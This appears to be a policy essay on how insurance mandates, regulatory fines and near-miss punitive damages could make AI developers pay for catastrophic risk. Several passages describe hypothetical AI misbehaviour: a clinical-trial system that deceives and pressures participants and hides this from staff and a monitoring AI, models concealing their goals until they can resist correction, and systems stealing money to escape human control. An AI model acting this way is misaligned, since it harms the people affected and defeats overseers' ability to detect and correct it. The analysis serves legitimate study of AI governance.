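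Compulsory insurance makes the company pay for more of the risk, and pay sooner. Shavell (2005) gives the example of someone who has $100,000 and a 1% chance of doing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, that person expects to lose $1,000. If they must buy $500,000 of cover, the premium is $5,000. If the insurer can see how careful they are, cutting the risk from 1% to 0.9% takes $500 off the premium, whereas without insurance it would save them only $100. A manager who expects to retire before any accident happens still has to pay this year's premium.

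But if the insurer can't see how careful its customer is, a fully insured company would pay the same premium whatever it did, so it would have no financial reason to take care. Shavell (1986) describes an electricity company with $200 million that might pay for extra safety inspections to protect that money, but not if it had a $1 billion insurance policy. This kind of moral hazard seems to be why the Soviet Union banned liability insurance.

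Insurance also depends on liability, according to comments in the Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025). An insurer charges for the damages its customer might owe, so if courts would not hold the developer responsible, the premium would be low no matter how dangerous the model was.

Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, objects in an abstract on LexBlog that broad strict liability would make people pay twice for insurance. Many accident victims already have health insurance, he argues, and companies would raise prices to cover the cost of insuring the same injuries again. People could end up worse off even if strict liability made products safer. This objection is serious for everyday injuries but much weaker for catastrophes, because most people and businesses have no insurance against the largest losses that AI could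 cause.

### What insurers cover now

Ordinary business insurance probably covers most of the harm AI has caused so far, even though few policies mention AI. In 2025, Trout found that insurance brokers expected existing policies to pay for things like false statements by chatbots and copyright claims. A technology company's professional liability policy might cover a customer's losses from a faulty model. Its general liability policy might pay if an AI agent built into a machine injured someone. When a policy's wording is ambiguous, courts tend to side with the policyholder.

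Insurers have noticed this, and more of them are explicitly excluding AI. Trout cites plans by Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, to introduce generative AI exclusions for general liability policies. A developer or deployer that renews its policy without reading the new terms could lose cover that it had a year earlier.

Other insurers, including the start-ups Armilla AI and Testudo and established companies such as Munich Re, sell cover specifically for AI. When Trout surveyed these policies in 2025, they covered only small and medium-sized accidents involving customers. A business that buys an AI agent may be able to insure against the agent's mistakes, but that insurance does not help people who aren't customers, such as patients in a hospital that loses power.

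Existing policies almost certainly exclude the worst cases. Trout lists warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. Policies also limit what the insurer pays for any one mistake. If the limit is $5 million per claim and a single data breach leads to 50 lawsuits, the insurer pays $5 million in total.

Trout wrote in January 2026 that even OpenAI and Anthropic couldn't buy enough insurance, with insurers "balking" at multibillion-dollar lawsuits over harms much smaller than a catastrophe. He also worries about how insurers would react to a disaster. The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost them $32.5 billion, and many then stopped covering terrorism. Major building projects stalled because banks wouldn't lend without that cover, until the government stepped in. If insurers suddenly excluded all AI risks, businesses that depend on AI could face a similar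 problem.

### Whether insurers would make AI safer

The best evidence against relying on insurers comes from cyber insurance, which covers losses from hacking and similar incidents. Insurers have sold it for more than two decades. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, conclude that it did little to make customers more secure, for several reasons:

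- **Missing data.** Companies didn't have to report most attacks, so insurers couldn't tell how common or costly they were. In 2019 and 2020 an unexpected wave of ransomware led insurers to double or triple many premiums.
- **Weak inspections.** Insurers relied on long questionnaires that missed important technical details. They hesitated to ask for more because customers might go to a competitor.
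- **Crude prices.** Most premiums depended on a company's revenue or industry, so better security earned little or no discount.
- **Lawyers.** Insurers sent lawyers to manage the response to an attack, and some of them kept the findings out of written records so that plaintiffs couldn't use them.

Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI to be harder still, because experts don't agree on which safeguards work and one flaw in a popular model could produce claims from thousands of customers at once. They prefer laws that make companies report risks and incidents, such as the one California passed in 2025.

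Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, has a commercial interest in the question, though he finished the research before joining and the company did not pay for it. He accepts much of the criticism but thinks cyber insurers have improved. They now scan customers' systems continuously and have agreed on some basic requirements, such as multi-factor authentication, which makes users confirm a login in a second way. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* also credits nervous insurers with helping to make multi-factor authentication standard.

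He argues that even crude premiums would help. If a developer paid more for running more agents, it would have a reason to run fewer, even if the insurer couldn't tell careful developers from careless ones. That would recover part of strict liability's effect on activity levels. But it would give developers no reason to be more careful, and cyber insurers also failed to reward care.

Insurers have done better when a few large customers faced rare and very expensive accidents. In the 1970s, American nuclear insurers put the chance of a serious incident at about 1 in 400 for each year a reactor ran, while a government report had put it at 1 in 20,000. Trout says the insurers' estimate was roughly right. He also cites studies in which insurance against catastrophic pollution, such as leaks from storage tanks, seems to have reduced the harm, while insurance against small, frequent pollution had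 little benefit and sometimes made things worse. An insurer can learn about small losses by waiting for claims, but a single catastrophe could ruin it, so it has to inspect its customers beforehand.

Frontier AI is more like nuclear power than ordinary cyber insurance in that it has few developers and potentially enormous losses, but its risks change quickly, as cyber risks do. Nuclear insurers employ engineers who inspect the same reactors year after year, but an AI insurer would have to examine a new model every few months, and the developers employ most of the people who know how to do that.

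The liability rule also affects how an insurer reduces its losses. Under negligence, the insurer can either prevent accidents or help customers look careful in court. An insurer that covered a whole industry might discourage better safeguards, because once some customers adopted them, courts would expect them from all. Under strict liability, lawyers could still argue about causation, but looking careful doesn't reduce the compensation owed. This is one reason Trout prefers no-fault liability.

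### An insurer owned by the developers

Trout proposes an insurance mandate that would apply only to the few developers at the frontier, and only to named catastrophes, including those that insurers normally exclude. Each developer would need at least about $2 billion of cover from a financially strong insurer. It could not use a pure captive, an insurance company that a business sets up to insure only itself. Google and Microsoft already have captives, but a captive would be unlikely to refuse to cover its owner's riskiest model.

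Trout expects, based on conversations with insurers, that a few would sell cover of up to several hundred million dollars, for an annual premium of 6% to 10% of that amount. They would probably refuse to cover much more than $500 million. He therefore wants the developers to form a mutual, a non-profit insurer that belongs to its customers. If they didn't, the government could make insurance companies offer the cover jointly, as a group of insurers does for nuclear plants.

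Members of a mutual have a reason to check on one another, as nuclear operators do under Price-Anderson. After Three Mile Island, those operators also formed a mutual. To buy insurance from it, an operator must join an industry body that inspects nuclear plants, and the inspection results affect the operator's premium. A mutual of AI developers could also pay for safety research that benefits all its members.

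This plan's weakness is that the members would be fierce competitors. A developer might not let a rival's engineers inspect an unreleased model, and members that all wanted to launch quickly could vote for lenient standards. The nuclear operators cooperated only after an accident frightened them, and they didn't compete with one another in the same way. Independent inspectors could keep a developer's secrets from its rivals, but a government would probably have to set minimum standards to stop the members from being too lenient.

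The required cover is also tiny compared with the risk, since a $2 billion policy would cover 0.2% of a $1 trillion catastrophe. At a premium of 10%, the policy would cost $200 million a year, about 0.5% of OpenAI's annualized third-quarter revenue, which would hardly slow OpenAI down. The benefit would have to come from the insurer's inspections and its power to refuse cover. The requirement could do more among smaller developers by keeping out those that couldn't pay for ordinary accidents, as the bond rule did among Texas oil drillers.

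Even $20 billion of cover would leave 98% of a $1 trillion loss uninsured. To make developers pay for that part of the risk, a government would have to charge them a fee in advance, or courts would have to award punitive damages after smaller accidents.

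## Why a fine cannot deter a catastrophe that leaves no one to collect it

A developer that goes bankrupt after an accident still loses everything it owns, so the prospect gives it some reason to be careful. A larger catastrophe might leave nobody to send the bill. The argument that penalties can't deter such an event has three premises:

1. A penalty that falls due after a catastrophe deters a developer only if the developer expects to pay it.
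2. Payment requires a defendant with money, someone entitled to collect it, and a court or other authority that can enforce the order.
3. Some catastrophes that AI might cause would leave at least one of these missing, and the worst would leave all three missing.

If the premises are true, a penalty payable only after such a catastrophe adds no deterrence, however large it is. The threat of prison adds none either, because imprisonment also requires a court and a surviving defendant.

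Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes for which compensation would not be feasible. Even an unlikely event can account for most of the expected harm if it is severe enough.

### The expected payment

Let p be the chance that a model causes a catastrophe, q the chance that anyone could collect a penalty afterwards, F the penalty and A the developer's assets. The developer's expected payment is p × q × min(F, A), where min means the smaller of the two. The table applies this formula to the earlier example of a developer worth $20 billion whose model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe.

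| Penalty | Expected payment if collection is certain | If the chance of collection is 10% | If nobody can collect |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $10 million | $1 million | $0 |
| $20 billion | $20 million | $2 million | $0 |
| $1 trillion | $20 million | $2 million | $0 |

The usual remedy for a low chance of payment is to multiply the damages, but raising the penalty has no further effect once it exceeds the developer's assets. If q, the chance of collection, is 10%, a court would have to raise a $10 billion penalty to $100 billion to restore its effect, but the developer has only $20 billion. If q is zero, no multiplier is large enough.

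In September 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the government would not give AI companies a "liability shield" while their own employees talked of a 10% chance of extinction (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). Refusing a shield preserves the companies' incentive to prevent accidents that people would survive, but it adds no incentive to prevent extinction, because no one would be left to collect damages with or without a shield.

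### What makes a harm irreversible

A harm is irreversible if nothing anyone could do afterwards, at any price, would restore what was lost. Whether a harm is irreversible is a separate question from whether anyone can collect damages for it. A court can still order the company responsible for a death to pay, while the owner of a ruined power grid may never get the money to rebuild it, even though rebuilding is possible.

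| Harm | Can anyone undo it? | Can the developer pay? | Can anyone collect? | Does a later penalty deter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent wipes a database, and repairs cost $2 million | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A model's error kills 100 people | No | Usually | Yes | Yes, if damages reflect the value of the lives |
| An attack does $1 trillion of damage | Partly | Only a fraction | Yes | Only up to the developer's assets |
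| Humanity dies out or permanently loses control to AI | No | No | No | No |

The first two premises are true in every row. The third is false for the database and the 100 deaths, and partly true for the $1 trillion attack, where the claimants and courts survive but most of the money doesn't exist. It is wholly true only in the last row.

Deaths are a harder case than the table suggests because money can't replace the person who died. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, an interview with Filan, Weil points out that American courts tend to value a life at less than the figure of about $10 million that regulators use, partly because damages leave out what the victim's life was worth to the victim. If courts awarded half that figure, developers would have too little reason to prevent deaths, even when they could easily pay the damages.

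In a permanent loss of control, people are still alive, but AI systems hold power and no longer obey them. Courts might still exist, but they couldn't enforce their orders. Weil adds a less extreme possibility, in which disruption stops the legal system from functioning. Survivors might rebuild the courts years later, but they would be unlikely to find a developer with any assets left.

Governments can sometimes pay when companies can't, as Japan's did after Fukushima. But Trout (2024) notes in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* that a government would be as unable to pay as anyone else after an existential catastrophe, meaning one that kills humanity or ends its future. Trout calls this an "extreme judgment-proof problem".

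### The value of waiting

Irreversible decisions involve a loss that is left out when benefits are compared with expected harm in the usual way. The economists Arrow and Fisher identified this loss in decisions about developing natural land in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). Fisher restated their model in a simple form in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997).

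A landowner can build on a piece of land now or wait. Building is permanent, and by the next period everyone will know how much the untouched land is worth. An owner who waits can then choose whichever use has turned out better, but this knowledge comes too late for an owner who has already built.

Let B₀ be the later benefit of leaving the land alone and B₁ the later benefit of having built on it. Both are uncertain today. The value of being able to choose after learning more is:

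E[max(B₀, B₁)] − max(E[B₀], E[B₁])

E means the average over everything that might happen. The first term is the average result of choosing the better use in each case. The second is the result of choosing the use that looks better on average, in advance. The difference is never negative, because a choice made with more information can't do worse on average. Economists call this difference option value, or quasi-option value, and it exists even for someone who doesn't mind taking risks.

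Suppose a developer can release a new model now or spend a year studying it. There is a 1% chance that the model has a hidden flaw that would eventually cause a $5 trillion catastrophe, and the study would reveal the flaw. For simplicity, assume the developer earns everything the model is worth to society.

| | Release now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit in the first year | $10 billion | $0 |
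| Later benefit if the model is safe | $100 billion | $100 billion |
| Later loss if it is dangerous | $5 trillion | $0, because nobody releases it |
| Average result for society | $59 billion | $99 billion |
| Average result for a developer that never pays for the catastrophe | $109 billion | $99 billion |

Releasing the model now would pass an ordinary cost-benefit test, because society would gain $59 billion on average. But waiting a year is better by $40 billion, because the option value of waiting is $50 billion and the delay costs $10 billion.

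If a court could collect the full $5 trillion, the developer would face the same gains and losses as society and would choose to wait. If nobody can collect, the developer gains $10 billion by releasing the model at once. Damages also don't compensate the public if the model is safe, because people lost the chance to decide with better information but nobody was injured and so nobody can sue.

Waiting has value only if someone uses the time to learn something. A year's delay without safety research would cost $10 billion and gain nothing. Waiting also preserves the choice only if no competitor releases an equally dangerous model in the meantime. Delay can also do irreversible harm, for instance to patients who die before AI helps find a treatment.

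### Putting a price on extinction

The size of the loss matters even if nobody can ever claim it, because it determines how much prevention is worth. Richard Posner, an American judge and a founder of the economic analysis of law, tried to estimate it in his 2004 book *Catastrophe*. He focused on asteroids, particle accelerators, climate change and bioterrorism, and set aside hostile superintelligent machines because he thought they would take decades of scientific progress to build.

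In *The Big One*, a review of Posner's book, Parson (2007) explains how Posner put the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion. He took 6 billion deaths, doubled them to allow for people who would never be born, and valued each life at $50,000. The usual value of a life at the time was a few million dollars, but Posner divided it by about 100 for risks of less than one in a million, partly because people tend to ignore such small risks.

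Parson finds none of Posner's reasons for that reduction persuasive. The reduction also implies, absurdly, that killing a quarter of humanity would be five times as bad as killing everyone. Posner valued each life at $2 million for a smaller and likelier asteroid that would kill 1.5 billion people, which put its cost at $3 quadrillion. With more conventional values per life, extinction would cost $24 quadrillion to $60 quadrillion, or 40 to 100 times his estimate.

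These numbers are rough estimates, not measurements. In a lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026), the economist and politician Andrew Leigh accepts that cost-benefit analysis is hard to apply when nobody can specify the probabilities, but argues that abandoning it would remove a disciplined way to consider the scale of the loss. Even at Posner's low figure of $600 trillion, a safeguard that costs $100 million is worth buying if it cuts the chance of extinction by more than 1 in 6 million.

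### Developers would die too

One objection is that the people who run AI companies don't need a fine to fear extinction, since they and their families would die too. Weil agrees that this matters to them, but argues that their concern for themselves and their families reflects only a tiny part of the loss.

A developer worth $1.25 trillion might have 5,000 employees, each with four close relatives. At $10 million per life, extinction would cost these 25,000 people $250 billion, and the loss of the company would bring the total to $1.5 trillion. At the same value per life, the loss for all 8 billion people alive would be $80 quadrillion, not counting future generations. If the developer considers only its own people and its own value, it leaves out more than 99.99% of the loss.

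A safeguard that cut the chance of extinction by one in a million would be worth $80 billion to the world but only $1.5 million to the developer, so the developer would not buy it for $10 million.

Weil gives the example of a developer with an even chance of making $100 billion and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. The bet is worth about $50 billion to the developer. Weil calls it a bad bet for the world, and it is if extinction costs $80 quadrillion, because the expected loss of $80 billion exceeds the expected gain. At Posner's figure of $600 trillion, the expected loss would be only $600 million, far less than the expected gain. Whether the bet is bad for the world therefore depends on how much a life is worth, but at either figure the world would lose far more than the developer.

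The objection is much stronger when the risk is large. The $10 million figure comes from how people deal with small risks, and Parson notes that a constant value of life makes sense only below a risk of roughly 1 in 1,000. Few executives would accept a 10% chance of killing their children for any amount of money. Anyone who believed that launching a model carried such a risk would have a strong reason not to launch it.

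But fear for their own life will make a leader more careful only if they believe the danger is real. Weil gives the example of Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time of the interview, who does not take the risk of extinction seriously.

Competition can outweigh the fear of extinction even among people who take it seriously. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models a race in which the winner takes the whole market but everybody suffers if the winner's AI goes wrong. Suppose the prize is worth $1 trillion, launching costs $100 billion, and the winning AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe.

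| Loss to each company from a catastrophe | Average result of launching first | Average result of coming second | Advantage of launching first |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $700 billion gain | $100 billion loss | $800 billion |
| $10 trillion | $200 billion loss | $1 trillion loss | $800 billion |
| $100 trillion | $9.2 trillion loss | $10 trillion loss | $800 billion |

The advantage of launching first is the same in every row because the second company suffers the catastrophe too, so the shared loss cancels out when a company compares the two positions. Tan calls situations like the last two rows the "suicide region", where launching is a losing bet but still better than letting a rival launch.

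Overconfidence makes this worse. If a company thinks its own model has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and its rival's has a 20% chance, and the catastrophe would cause a loss of $10 trillion, the advantage it sees in launching first rises from $800 billion to $1.8 trillion. The company can then justify racing as a way to make a catastrophe less likely.

Tan's result depends on assuming that the rival will launch anyway. If both companies held back, neither would gain or lose anything, which is better than either outcome in the last two rows. Tan acknowledges a 2025 model from the research organisation RAND, in which cooperation can be stable if the loss from a catastrophe would exceed the benefit of being first. That model describes the choice before a race starts, while Tan's describes a race already under way. Bessent said that AI companies can slow down whenever they want to, but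 in Tan's model a company that slows down alone merely comes second.

A penalty that only the company launching an unsafe model pays doesn't cancel out in this way, so it can make launching first less attractive. But Tan concludes that the penalty must be due before the catastrophe.

### Preventing smaller disasters

Another objection is that most AI disasters would fall far short of extinction. If the precautions that prevent these disasters also prevent the worst ones, a developer that fears ordinary damages will reduce the risk of extinction even though it doesn't expect to pay damages for extinction itself.

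Tan makes a version of this argument. A developer launching a model can't know how bad a failure would be, and the same misalignment (the model having goals its designers didn't intend) could lead to a survivable disaster or to extinction. A precaution against misalignment would therefore reduce both risks. This seems right for some failures. For example, a developer that properly isolated its test environment after the July break-in would be protected against a similar escape by a much more dangerous model.

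A developer will look for the cheapest way to reduce the damages it expects to pay. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing a $10 billion accident, whose damages the developer could pay, and a separate 0.1% chance of causing extinction. Three safeguards are available.

| Safeguard | Cost | Effect | Expected damages it saves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better isolation and monitoring | $40 million | Halves both risks | $50 million |
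| Filters for common mistakes | $20 million | Halves the risk of the $10 billion accident | $50 million |
| Tests for goals that the model hides | $20 million | Halves the risk of extinction | $0 |

If better isolation were the only option, the developer would buy it, which would also lower the risk of extinction. But the filters save the same amount of money at half the price, so the developer buys them instead. Isolation would then save only another $25 million, which is less than its $40 million price. The developer never buys the tests for hidden goals either. The filters reduce accidents but leave the risk of extinction unchanged.

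In the comments on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of his proposal, Weil writes that liability could lead companies to eliminate small incidents without doing much about the catastrophic risk. He thinks liability can deter large disasters only if they are linked to smaller, more likely ones, and he would adjust the damages after near misses to strengthen that link.

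So ordinary liability probably reduces the risk of extinction somewhat. How much depends on how often the failures that cause small accidents are the same ones that could cause the largest, a technical question nobody can yet answer well. Liability helps least with a model that behaves well until it is powerful enough to resist correction, because such a model might cause no small accidents.

### Fines for breaking a safety rule

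The argument that no one would be left to collect a fine applies only to penalties imposed after a catastrophe. If a law requires a safety test and a developer skips it, a regulator can fine the developer the following month, while the courts are open and the company has money to pay. The developer's expected payment is the fine multiplied by the chance that the regulator catches the violation and collects, regardless of the chance of a catastrophe.

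The fine only has to make breaking the rule more expensive than obeying it, so it doesn't have to match the harm. If a test costs $50 million, a $200 million fine with an even chance of detection is enough, because the expected fine is $100 million. This is true even if the test prevents a loss of $600 trillion.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The higher limit applies, so the €15 million matters only for companies with turnover below €500 million. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Both state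 laws mainly require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was equivalent to $40 billion a year. The table shows how quickly it would earn enough to pay each maximum fine.

| Law | Maximum fine for OpenAI | Time to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | About $1.2 billion | 11 days |
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 13 minutes |
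| RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | 13 minutes |
| RAISE Act, later violation | $3 million | 39 minutes |

The European figure is somewhat too high, because the AI Act uses turnover from the previous financial year and OpenAI has been growing quickly.

Suppose skipping a required test would let a developer of this size launch a month earlier and earn an extra $500 million. If it had a 50% chance of being caught, it would expect to pay $600 million under the EU's maximum fine, so it would do the test. Under SB 53, it would expect to pay $500,000 for one violation, a thousandth of the extra earnings. The fine would matter only if California counted hundreds of violations. Bad publicity might deter the company more than the fine would.

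Even the EU's fine looks small compared with the prize in Tan's race. A company that expects to win a $1 trillion market would readily pay $1.2 billion for a head start. The Commission's power to restrict a model's access to the European market is probably the stronger deterrent.

These laws also punish developers only for breaking a rule. SB 53 makes a developer follow its own published safety plan, so a developer that writes a weak plan and follows it owes no fine. Ramakrishnan wants government bodies or neutral experts to have the power to ensure that developers properly investigate and reduce their risks. Liability alone gives developers an incentive to avoid finding out about a danger, and a fine for refusing to investigate would work against that incentive.

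The summer's break-ins may be the first test of the European fines. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the EU's AI Office has been looking into OpenAI and Anthropic, but that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers what happened. Some argue that the Act's research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, the fines don't apply to some of the most dangerous work developers do.

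*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in early December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies and could open formal investigations that month. That would be about five months after the break-in at Hugging Face, and any fine would come later still. Such delays matter little after an ordinary accident, but if a developer broke a rule and its model caused an existential catastrophe before the regulator had finished its case, nobody would collect that fine either.

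## Ways to charge for a catastrophe before it happens

A developer will pay for a catastrophe that destroys the courts only if payment is due beforehand. It could be due when a smaller accident reveals the danger, or before the developer trains the model. In either case, someone has to decide how much to charge for a disaster that hasn't happened.

### Punitive damages after a near miss

In his 2024 paper on tort law and catastrophic risk, Weil proposes charging developers after a near miss. If an AI system causes harm that its developer can pay for, and the incident suggests that the harm could have been far worse, the court would add punitive damages for the larger harm the developer risked.

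Weil gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky new drug. The system can't recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives and pressures people into taking part. It hides what it has done from the staff and from a weaker AI system that monitors it. The drug makes 100 participants ill, and each suffers $100,000 of harm, so ordinary compensation comes to $10 million.

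The system was pursuing its task in a way that nobody intended, and a more patient system might have behaved well until it could do much more damage. Suppose the jury finds that deploying it carried a 0.2% risk of a catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion on average. The expected harm would then be $2 billion, so Weil would add that amount in punitive damages, or $20 million for each participant.

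A $2 billion award is the right charge only if every deployment of this kind produces a near miss. If only one in ten does, the company expects to pay $200 million per deployment, so the court would have to multiply the award by ten.

| Chance that a deployment produces a near miss | Near misses per catastrophe | Expected charge if the award is $2 billion | Award that makes the expected charge $2 billion |
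|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 500 | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| 10% | 50 | $200 million | $20 billion |
| 1% | 5 | $20 million | $200 billion |

A developer worth $20 billion could just pay the award in the 10% row. It couldn't pay the one below.

### How the formula divides the charge

In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil gives a formula for the punitive damages S that each plaintiff would receive:

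S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

- N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large for anyone to collect compensation.
- CP is the plaintiff's own compensation.
- CT is the total expected harm that the developer could pay for.
- EP measures how far precautions against this plaintiff's injury would also reduce the catastrophic risk.
- EA is the average of that measure across all the injuries the developer could pay for.

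Whether the formula corrects for rare near misses depends on how CT is defined. Weil defines it as expected harm, but later writes that estimating it means working out the harm the system has actually done. In the one-in-ten case, the expected compensable harm is 10% of $10 million, or $1 million. Each participant's $100,000 is a tenth of that, so each receives $200 million and the company pays $20 billion, the correct amount. If CT is instead the $10 million of harm that actually happened, the company pays $2 billion and its expected charge stays at $200 million. A statute using this formula should therefore define CT as expected harm.

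The last part of the formula assigns more of the charge to injuries that share causes with a catastrophe. Suppose deception harmed only 50 of the participants, while the other 50 received a wrong dose because the system confused two units of measurement. Precautions that halved the harm from deception would also halve the catastrophic risk, which gives an EP of 1. Precautions that halved the dosing errors would reduce the catastrophic risk by only 10%, which gives an EP of 0.2. The average is 0.6, so each deceived participant receives about $33 million and each of the others about $7 million.

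Weil relies on this weighting to stop developers from preventing only the small accidents, but EP ÷ EA is a ratio, so it only divides the $2 billion among the plaintiffs. If every injury had an EP of 0.05, the ratio would be 1 and the company would still owe the full amount, although preventing those injuries would barely reduce the risk of catastrophe. The incentive to reduce that risk comes mainly from N. A safeguard that halves N halves the punitive damages, even if just as many people get hurt in small accidents.

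### If there are no near misses

The proposal depends on dangerous systems causing small accidents first. Weil told Filan this could happen for several reasons. A system might have no goals beyond its immediate task, so getting caught afterwards wouldn't deter it. Another might steal money from people online to build up its resources in a failed attempt to escape human control.

Weil also argues that punitive damages can deter a developer that has seen no near misses, as long as it thinks they are likely. If the law is clear beforehand, the developer might work so hard to avoid the damages that no court ever awards them. Filan replied that ten cases would be much better than one because awards vary from jury to jury, and Weil agreed that more would help.

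The largest harm the scheme can cover, though, is the most the developer and its insurer can pay, multiplied by the number of near misses per catastrophe. Weil points out that with 1,000 near misses for each catastrophe, punitive damages could cover a harm 1,000 times the insurable maximum. He thinks they would probably fail to deter the most extreme risks if there were only ten.

If the developer can pay $20 billion for each near miss, 1,000 near misses per catastrophe would cover a $20 trillion disaster. Such charges couldn't realistically cover human extinction, which would cost $80 quadrillion at $10 million per life and so require 4 million near misses for every extinction. Even Posner's low figure of $600 trillion would require 30,000. The threat of a smaller charge would still have some effect, but much less than the size of the risk would justify.

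Weil (2024) concedes in *The limits of liability* that the mechanism would not work for catastrophic risks that are unlikely to produce warnings. He told Filan that even if one system gave no warning, a slightly different one might, so developers would still have some reason to guard against its failures. That is plausible for a fault that many models share, but less so for a model that deliberately hides its goals.

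Charging for the larger risk after a near miss also requires someone to sue. Hugging Face chose not to sue for damages after the July break-in, so no court could award compensation and add the charge to it.

### The incentive to hide small accidents

A developer can avoid near-miss damages without becoming any safer, either by preventing only the small accidents or by hiding them.

Suppose the developer in the one-in-ten case finds a cheap filter that halves the chance of a near miss but leaves the catastrophic risk unchanged. If courts don't scale the award, the filter cuts the developer's expected charge from $200 million to $100 million. If they use expected harm for CT, the award doubles to $40 billion and the expected charge stays at $2 billion. But a developer worth only $20 billion can't pay that award, so its expected charge still falls to $1 billion. Weil acknowledges that a filter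 that prevented every near miss would remove the charge completely.

Punitive damages also make hiding an accident far more profitable. If a developer has an 80% chance of concealing the harm to the 100 participants, concealment saves it an average of $8 million when it owes only compensation and $1.6 billion when it also owes $2 billion in punitive damages. Under Weil's rule, Anthropic's decision to search its test records for break-ins and disclose them could have cost it billions of dollars.

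Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could impose extra damages on a developer that loses a case if it had failed to discover and disclose the incident, or had not hired credible independent investigators. For disclosure to be cheaper in this example, a hidden accident would have to cost the developer at least five times as much as a disclosed one. Halving the award for developers that report would not be enough, because they would still owe about $1 billion, compared with an expected $400 million if they kept quiet. Ramakrishnan doubts that any change to liability rules could fully overcome the incentive not to look for harm.

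He also warns that a developer might take more risks between an accident and the verdict, because if it expects a ruinous judgment, only an enormous profit can save it. Weil's awards are especially likely to cause this problem because they are large enough to threaten a company after a fairly small accident.

### Can a jury estimate the risk?

Nobody can observe a 0.2% risk of catastrophe. If experts put it anywhere between 0.002% and 2%, the punitive damages in Weil's example could range from $20 million to $20 billion.

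Weil suggests testing the model for particular ways it could cause a catastrophe. For each one, experts would estimate the chance that the model is capable of it, the chance that the model would do it if it could, and the resulting harm. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the model could help release a dangerous pathogen, a 1% chance that it would do so if it could, and $1 trillion of harm. Multiplying these adds $1 billion to N. Another route with a 5% chance that the model is capable, a 2% chance that it would act if it could, and the same harm adds another $1 billion. The total is a minimum, because experts will not have thought of every route.

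In reply to people who doubt that juries could do this, Weil argues that every policy on AI risk, including a regulator's choice of safety rules, depends on an estimate, stated or not, of how large the risk is. Weil adds that a jury would know more than a regulator setting rules in advance, because it would have seen how the system failed.

N is the risk that a reasonable person with the developer's information would have estimated before deployment. Weil says the accident can help experts choose which dangers to examine, but it should not change their estimate of how likely those dangers were. He told Filan that the way a system failed may still reveal what the developer knew or should have known. The distinction is sensible, but jurors would find it hard to apply, because people who have just heard how a system deceived 100 patients may well overestimate how obvious the danger was.

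Weil argues that juries only need to be right on average, but the limit on what a developer can pay undermines this argument. Suppose the correct award is $20 billion and juries are equally likely to award $10 billion or $30 billion. Their average award is correct, but a developer worth $20 billion would pay either $10 billion or $20 billion, an average of $15 billion.

Trout objects that these awards would be inconsistent, would not use all the available information, and would give a developer very little guidance on what to fix. A developer might decide that better lawyers are a safer investment than better safeguards. Weil's reliance on expectations strengthens this objection, because a developer can't respond to a charge it can't predict.

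Under the American rule, damages leave out what a life was worth to the victim. Weil points out that if a court took this literally, the damages for a quick and painless human extinction would be zero, because there would be no medical bills, suffering or bereaved relatives. He doesn't expect a court that accepted the rest of his argument to apply the rule so literally, but he would like statutes to count the value of each life.

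### Limits in American law

Current law allows punitive damages only for malice, recklessness or similarly bad conduct. Weil wants them allowed even when a developer showed neither malice nor recklessness, because a careful developer can still create a risk that compensation will never cover. A. Mitchell Polinsky and Shavell long ago proposed using punitive damages to multiply awards when wrongdoers often escape liability, but, as Weil admits, courts have not adopted their approach.

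Recklessness might be easier to prove than he assumes, at least in flagrant cases. Ramakrishnan thinks a developer would invite punitive damages if it defended releasing a dangerous model by claiming it had been unable to reduce the danger.

The constitutional limit is harder to get around. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court struck down a $145 million punitive award that came on top of $1 million in compensation. It held that few awards above a single-digit ratio of punitive damages to compensation would satisfy due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair legal treatment. The ratio is 200 to 1 in Weil's example and would be 2,000 to 1 in the one-in-ten case.

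The Court has sometimes allowed more. In 1993 it upheld $10 million in punitive damages against an oil and gas company whose scheme had cost the victim only $19,000, partly because the scheme could have cost that victim millions. This helps Weil because potential harm can count. But in 2007 the Court held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant directly for harm to people outside the case. Nearly all of the $1 trillion in Weil's example would fall on such people.

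Weil replies that some precedents support high ratios. He also suggested to Filan that a statute that set out the charge in advance might address much of the Court's concern, because companies would know what they could owe. But notice is only part of that concern, so even a clear statute might not survive a challenge. Trout adds that the change would affect all of tort law. Weil agrees that it would be odd to change punitive damages only for AI, but he expects little effect elsewhere, because other laws already displace most tort claims over catastrophic risks.

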